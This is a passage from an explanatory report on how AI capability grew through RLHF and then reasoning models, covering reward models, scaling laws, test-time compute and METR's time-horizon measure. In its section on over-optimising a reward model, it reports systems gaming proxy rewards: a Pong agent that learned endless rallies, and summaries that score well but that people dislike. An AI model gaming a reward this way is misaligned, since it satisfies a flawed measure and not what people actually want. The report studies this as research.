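This is the logistic function again, and the difference between the rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers A. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training minimises -ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made, so this pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

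The reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that people compared. Step 4 therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) - β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 2 has become 20 times more likely. The penalty is 0.1 · ln 20, or about 0.3, which reduces the reward to 1.7. The average of the log ratio over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

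### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind first developed this use of preferences for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. With 700 comparisons, their system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without access to the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

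*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) brought the method to language models. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the resulting summaries were largely copied text, which the contractors liked more than the researchers did. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their contractors more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on example summaries. Part of the tuned model's advantage came from writing longer summaries.

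Google tried instruction tuning without human preference data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-weight model on them. The resulting model, FLAN, was tested on kinds of tasks excluded from this training. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given solved examples.

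InstructGPT combined example answers, human preferences and a broad range of requests. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on FLAN's data. That data was weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

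Fine-tuning on example answers took 4.9 petaflop-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The tuning lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation, but mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI credited human feedback with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, another chatbot trained with human feedback, as The Decoder noted in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

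### A jump more than a climb

Most of the gain came from turning a model that continues text into one that answers requests, a change that can happen only once per model. Later tuning can still improve the answers, but by then the model already attempts the task. Laboratories have to tune each new pretrained model again, so the gains don't add up from one model to the next.

Users could get a good part of the gain without any training by putting examples in GPT-3's prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.73, and its 71% win rate over GPT-3 with examples corresponds to 0.90. The examples therefore raised GPT-3's reward by about 0.8, nearly half of the total gain. This assumes that one reward scale fits all three systems, which is only roughly true of human preferences.

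The returns to more training with human feedback fell quickly, although its low cost could also have meant that the method had barely begun to scale. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building larger models.

### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a system trained to maximise its scores can learn to exploit its errors. Christiano and colleagues had already seen this in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising more strongly against the reward model improved summaries at first but then made them worse, until people tended to dislike the summaries it scored highly.

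Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. One way of optimising was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed these formulas:

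Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α - βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α - β ln d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how fast the proxy becomes misleading. This β is unrelated to the penalty above. For best-of-n, the slope is α - 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β - 1).

As an example with invented constants, let α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The KL divergence is ln n - (n - 1)/n, which gives the number of answers for each d:

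| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 answers. With 22,000 to choose from, the best proxy score is higher still, but the gold score is back where it was with six. One question in Gao and colleagues' experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" among ten answers, but a sentence about a tornado among 100. Scores for single questions are erratic, though, and the formulas describe only averages.

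Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

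This curve turns down after its peak instead of levelling off, so it is not an S-curve. The peak can be raised, however. Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, and more comparisons generally raised the gold score once there were more than about 2,000 of them. Gao and colleagues also calculated that training a new reward model on fresh comparisons in each of k rounds should add β · d · ln k to the gold score, within limits. How much human feedback can improve a model therefore depends on how much the reward model improves with more data and compute.

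### Returns to more feedback

*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, on just 1,000 prompts and answers, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes. It reported competitive results on a wide range of prompts, without any reinforcement learning. However, the model was less robust than commercial ones, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak answer. Writing such good examples also took effort that would be hard to scale up. Very little data was evidently enough to get much of the effect of tuning, but making the model reliable required more.

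Hou, Du and colleagues tested scaling most directly in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), training more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion weights. Their smallest model averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with a reward model of 32 billion weights and four sampled answers per prompt raised the average to 53.5%, and 16 answers per prompt raised it only to 53.6%. Most reasoning scores rose early in training and then flattened, while the reward, a proxy for answer quality, kept climbing.

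Larger models also gained less. With the same reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 percentage points at 9 billion weights to 1.9 at 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they compared two model sizes. Some of this decline may come from keeping the reward model fixed, because a reward model much smaller than the model it trains may not be able to improve it much further.

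Hou and colleagues concluded that the method scales less well than pretraining. Their evidence mostly concerns mathematics, code and science questions, and they trained their reward model partly on whether answers were correct. This makes it weaker evidence about helpfulness or tone, the qualities for which laboratories most need human judgement. On a benchmark of general preferences, however, a smaller reward model gave better results than a larger one.

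More data can even make a model worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell as the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, and suggested that good prompts are scarce.

Reward models themselves scale better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reported that its reward models' validation loss fell as a power law in size and compute. But reward models predict people's choices, and people often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, and the largest models were approaching the accuracy of a single person.

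Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law for the whole process. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(ln M, K))

In one model, tuning amounts to picking the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The quality of the best of M answers grows only with the square root of ln M. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. The formula has no ceiling, but each doubling of the data adds less than the one before.

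A test of the law over that range used a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of human raters. The law explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but so did a plain logarithm, while a straight line explained only 57%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the steeply falling returns.

Choosing comparisons well can reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and the language model continually as labels arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to guide which answers people compared. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched conventional training on 200,000. Extrapolating from this result, they expect a million labels to match a billion used conventionally. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, a tenfold increase from 200,000 labels would raise the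 gain by only about 9%. But the law assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance, so it may not apply to a system that chooses them as it learns.

Models have also taken over some of the human work. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method of 2022 used a model instead of people to judge harmlessness. *ALMA* (2024) used a model to write 100 million prompts from 5,000 seed prompts, then sorted them into a million clusters so that each round of training could draw on a varied selection. Using models makes feedback cheaper, but a model that replaces human raters is another proxy, and optimising against it too hard carries the same risk.

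### Whether tuning adds ability

*LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which style of answer to use. If so, human feedback made the gains of the pretraining S-curve usable but added little to them.

Tuning needs little data and compute, which supports the hypothesis that it brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. InstructGPT also supports it, because the model can follow instructions in French and answer questions about code even though both were rare in its tuning data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

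The mathematics of the drift penalty only partly supports this claim. The model that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β), so an answer that the starting model could never give stays impossible. But if β is 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Reinforcement learning can make an extremely rare answer common, and whether that counts as a new ability depends on the definition.

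*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to get a given performance from a model. In its tests, pretrained models could already be made to perform strongly, but tuned models needed far shorter programs to do so. Critics reply that performance on many tasks levels off only after a lot of fine-tuning, which would be odd if the pretrained model already had the ability. *Represented but misread* (2026) also cites a study in which later training gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing.

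The type of training does not by itself show whether tuning created an ability or brought out an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that very good example answers can teach a model behaviour it would not otherwise have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model may only amplify existing behaviour. InstructGPT had such a penalty and learned from a small number of fairly ordinary answers. The evidence favours the view that this kind of tuning mostly brought out existing ability.

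Human feedback had its own method, its own measure of success (people's preferences), and its own resource to scale (people's comparisons of model outputs), which Jack Morris counts as a new source of data. But adding more comparisons brought little improvement after the initial jump, so human feedback fits the definition of a sub-paradigm better than that of a long S-curve. Reinforcement learning brought more sustained gains once laboratories replaced the reward model with programs that checked answers.

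### Dates for this curve

The precursor is a June 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, although others had trained simpler systems on human comparisons for several years. The best date for take-off is March 2022, when InstructGPT appeared. A model by Stiennon and colleagues had outperformed much larger ones in September 2020, but only at summarising. InstructGPT meets the definition of take-off only loosely, because OpenAI's contractors judged it on OpenAI's own prompts.

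Saturation falls somewhere between May 2023, when *LIMA* got much of the effect from 1,000 examples, and December 2024, when Hou and colleagues measured the plateau directly, or 14 to 33 months after take-off. This range applies to returns on effort. Nobody has isolated the method's progress over time, because successive chatbots also had better pretraining. Asghari and colleagues' result could still reopen the question of saturation if their extrapolation holds.

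## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and test-time compute

Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result or by running code against a set of tests. These checks are much harder for a model to exploit than a reward model is. Developers can scale both the compute for this training and test-time compute, which is the compute the finished model uses on each question.

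### Writing out the steps

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about two operations per weight. If it answers a word problem with a single number, it must finish the whole calculation within that amount. Writing out the steps first lets it do the same amount of arithmetic again for every extra token, and later tokens can use earlier results.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got ordinary pretrained models to write out intermediate steps by putting worked solutions in the prompt instead of bare answers. With eight such solutions, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. The technique required no further training, but it worked only with sufficiently large models.

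A model can also use more compute by attempting a question several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 independent attempts is 96%. If its chance on each attempt is 0.1%, that figure is only 6%. The system then needs a way to pick out the right answer, such as a majority vote or a second model that scores the attempts.

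Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the best way to use test-time compute depends on how hard the question is. Adapting the method to each question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-n sampling. With the same total number of operations, a small model with extra test-time compute could beat one 14 times larger, but only on questions the small model already sometimes got right. This is probably because, under the formula, extra attempts help little when p is close to zero.

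*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a more extreme example of substituting test-time compute for model size, in which a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a set of competition mathematics problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several strategies on eight open models. No strategy was best in every case, but the best achievable result rose steadily with compute.

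### o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to break problems into simpler steps, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. It gives few details of the training. These are its results for single attempts, with the gains converted to log-odds:

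| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 74.4% | 3.3 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 60.3% | 94.8% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 50.6% | 77.3% | 1.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 90.8% | 0.3 |

The AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. The gains were largest in mathematics and smallest in general knowledge. Part of the difference may come from the general-knowledge test, MMLU, whose highest achievable score Krakauer estimated at about 94%.

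Letting the model attempt each problem many times raised scores further. On the AIME, it scored 83% when a majority vote among 64 answers decided the result, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further in programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems. It scored 213 points under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

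Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement to a new training method rather than much more training compute. But the improvement was uneven. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, published a much fuller account of its own method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any example answers. Each training step worked as follows:

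1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning first and its final answer in a fixed format.
2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for following the format.
3. The program compared each reward r_i with the rewards of the other answers to the same question: A_i = (r_i - mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Training made the tokens in answers with a positive A_i more likely and those in answers with a negative A_i less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised drift from an earlier copy of the model.

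Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that all follow the format. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is 1.73 for each correct answer and -0.58 for each wrong one. If only one answer is correct, its A_i is 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a supply of questions that the model sometimes gets right.

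Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not favour length. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both the score and the typical length jumped. Training had evidently taught the model to make use of longer answers, and therefore of more test-time compute.

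R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added training on several thousand example chains of thought and a reward for sticking to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. The last stage of reinforcement learning also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. Longer training on preferences risked the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. DeepSeek used no reward models for mathematics and code.

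### The S-curve of a training run

Of the five methods, this is the only one whose training researchers have themselves described with an S-shaped law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of answers that are correct after training with compute C. It starts at R₀ and has a ceiling of A. C_mid is the compute that achieves half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If x = ln C, the gain R(C) - R₀ equals (A - R₀) / (1 + e^(-B(x - ln C_mid))), which is a logistic function of ln C instead of time.

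For their standard recipe on a model with eight billion weights, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. These values imply the following progress:

| GPU-hours | 1,271 | 2,542 | 5,084 | 10,168 | 20,336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total gain | 21% | 50% | 79% | 93% | 98% |

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for their longest run. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted the second half well and put the ceiling on the model's score at 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data put it at 1.0. Since 0.645 is far below the maximum possible score, the levelling-off cannot be a side effect of scores being capped at 100%.

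The slow start of the S-curve is less certain. Most of the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rose quickly and almost in a straight line. A straight line curves upwards on a logarithmic axis, so whether the start looks slow depends on whether compute is plotted on a linear or logarithmic axis.

A recipe's ceiling and its efficiency are separate properties. B and C_mid determine how soon a recipe approaches its ceiling, and A determines how good the model eventually gets. Changes to the standard recipe affected them differently:

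| Recipe | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| More questions per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Training with longer answers takes over four times as much compute to reach the halfway point but ends at a higher ceiling, so a short trial could lead a laboratory to choose the worse recipe. Some ceilings depended on small technical details. For example, computing the last part of the network at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The margin of error for the ceiling, A, is about 0.02.

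The ceiling therefore depends on the recipe, the model and the questions. The larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so better pretraining can raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning. The runs also reused the same 53,000 or so questions, and fresh ones might have raised the ceiling too. A laboratory that improves the recipe, the model or the questions can move to a higher S-curve without changing its basic method.

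Other runs have not levelled off. Meta reported steady gains per tenfold increase in training for Muse Spark, a model it introduced in April 2026. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped law and a straight line in log compute to two training runs, then nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were almost identical at first. During the extra training, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code followed the S-shaped law and levelled off. They also proved that, in a simplified model of the training, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, so a good S-shaped fit to a short run is weak evidence of a ceiling.

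### Training compute or longer answers

o1's launch included two charts of AIME scores, one against training compute and one against test-time compute. In November 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared their slopes. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or half as much in log-odds. By this estimate, it takes 10,000 times more training to match the effect of 100 times more test-time compute.

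A later chart of o1 and o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. The log-odds rose by 0.76 per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.69 in the earlier chart. The charts use different versions of the AIME, but they show no sign that returns to training compute were falling.

Much of the benefit of the training came from making longer answers useful. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its reasoning successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better, but it could make good use of answers about 30 times longer. The early reasoning models may have cost only 1% more to train, but each answer of that length costs 30 times as much.

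Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had estimated the slopes from a few points on charts, most of which gave no compute figures. It added that better recipes can steepen the training curve, as Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's on comparable tests. The extra cost of long answers may also be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million and cost roughly a third as much.

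Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. The trend may look faster on benchmarks than in real use, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very fast at first because it started small. o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had taken about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would perhaps reach the scale of those runs within a year. It could then grow only as fast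 as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

Slower growth in compute would by itself slow progress sharply, even if each tenfold increase kept producing the same gain. If that gain is 0.7 units of log-odds on the AIME, as in o1's chart, growing compute tenfold every four months adds 2.1 units a year, but growing it fourfold a year adds only 0.4.

Ord expected the slowdown to be severe. When reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that laboratories might manage one or two more large increases before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Under a similar forecast from early 2026, METR's time horizons would return to their slower, pre-2024 growth in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning grew to a sizeable share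 of compute.

The prediction about compute soon came true for at least one company. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Progress was fast but not explosive. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) noted in August that large increases in reinforcement learning had not brought very large jumps, and that o3 might have been a one-time gain. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* concluded that reasoning models had probably pushed 2025 progress somewhat above trend, without a break as large as AlexNet's.

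Ord's wider pessimism rested partly on the belief that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster in February 2026. Since then, gains in overall capability have been hard to attribute to reinforcement learning, because pretraining was improving at the same time. Ivanov's comparison of open models is more informative because it found that scores kept rising even among models with the same pretraining loss. Training after pretraining, test-time compute, or both were therefore still bringing gains. At least for open models, progress from these sources had not stopped, though it may have slowed.

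### New ability or better sampling

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or only make it more likely to use the ones it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. The trained models beat the models they had started from when each had one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

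An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average score for a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the original model almost certainly solves both and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models were just guessing. They looked at 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that one of these models had solved, and 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, as we would expect if it could already have produced them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. But the study used open models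 with modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and it did not settle whether more training would change the result.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) for longer, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported that it found strategies the starting model could not find "even under extensive sampling". But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of training steps the gains shrank, and performance stagnated or began to fall.

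The newest evidence supports parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues found that training usually lowered the share of mathematics problems a model could solve within 1,024 attempts. Mathematics training raised the equivalent share from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved. Adding code to the training data reversed the effect on a programming benchmark.

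They also sorted answers by the strategy behind them. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was missing from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy with a 2% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 answers 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

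The distinction matters less on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 99% raises the chance of completing the task to 37%. The model could already do each step, but it completed the whole task too rarely to be useful. Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many long software tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute.

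Reasoning models would count as a separate sub-paradigm even if all their underlying ability came from pretraining, because they have their own training method, two things to scale and their own measure of success, which is accuracy on problems with checkable answers. But if reinforcement learning mostly selects among strategies a model already has, their curve is less independent, because its ceiling depends heavily on pretraining. The higher ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' larger model fits that view.

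### Tasks that are hard to check

Gains were weaker from the start on tasks without a clear right answer. When OpenAI asked people to compare o1-preview with GPT-4o on open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The result for data analysis shows that a task can benefit without having a single right answer, so there is no sharp line between checkable and uncheckable work.

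For writing or advice, developers still need human preferences or a model that predicts them, which brings back the problems of reward models. In 2025, Epoch AI considered it highly uncertain how well reasoning training would carry over beyond mathematics and code. By February 2026, it had reported that much of the effort since o3 had gone into applying reinforcement learning to other fields.

Results from 2026 show that training on checkable problems can also fail to improve performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Some of those tasks also have checkable answers, so part of the weakness outside mathematics comes from which problems the training includes and could shrink with broader training. These were small open models,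 and the leading companies train on a much wider range of problems.

### Dates for this curve

The precursor to reasoning models was chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues published in January 2022. Reasoning models took off in September 2024 with o1, which scored far higher than GPT-4o on the same mathematics and science tests. o1 also shifted other groups' work toward reasoning models, and DeepSeek, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia had all released their own by May 2025.

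This curve has no saturation date as of December 2026. Individual training runs do level off, some within 20,000 GPU-hours, but better recipes and larger models have raised the performance at which they do so. By late 2025, some laboratories could probably no longer increase training compute tenfold cheaply. That would slow progress per year, but it is not evidence that each tenfold increase in compute produces less progress than before.

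## Whether the overall record shows separate curves

Two records of progress are broad enough to show whether the field's overall progress curve bent where one method gave way to another. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. Both cover only language models. The oldest model with a time horizon is GPT-2, from 2019, and the ECI data used below start with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Both records therefore leave out convolutional networks and recurrent translation systems, so any bends must come from the last three methods.

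### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

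METR then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 - p)) = α - β · log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t. The constant α depends on the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when log₂ t = α/β, which gives the 50% time horizon. In an invented example with α = 4.2, β = 0.6 and t in minutes, the 50% time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The model succeeds 77% of the time on 32-minute tasks and 23% of the time on 512-minute tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only 26 minutes.

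Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

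The formula also implies that if β is the same for every model, doubling the time horizon adds β to the log-odds of success on every task. Exponential growth in time horizons is therefore a steady gain in log-odds, and a method whose log-odds rise steadily appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, using one β for all models predicted held-out results better than METR's original approach of fitting a separate β for each.

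### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for exams that estimates the ability of the people taking them and the difficulty of the questions together. A common version is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If b is 140 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 150 has a 73% chance.

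The ECI uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a point on the ECI has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. But equal steps in θ are equal steps in log-odds on any given benchmark, so steady progress gives a straight line here too.

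### One break, around the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each. One was a single straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all others, and a third was a straight line that could bend once. The other five could only speed up, and the fastest of them reached infinity at a finite date.

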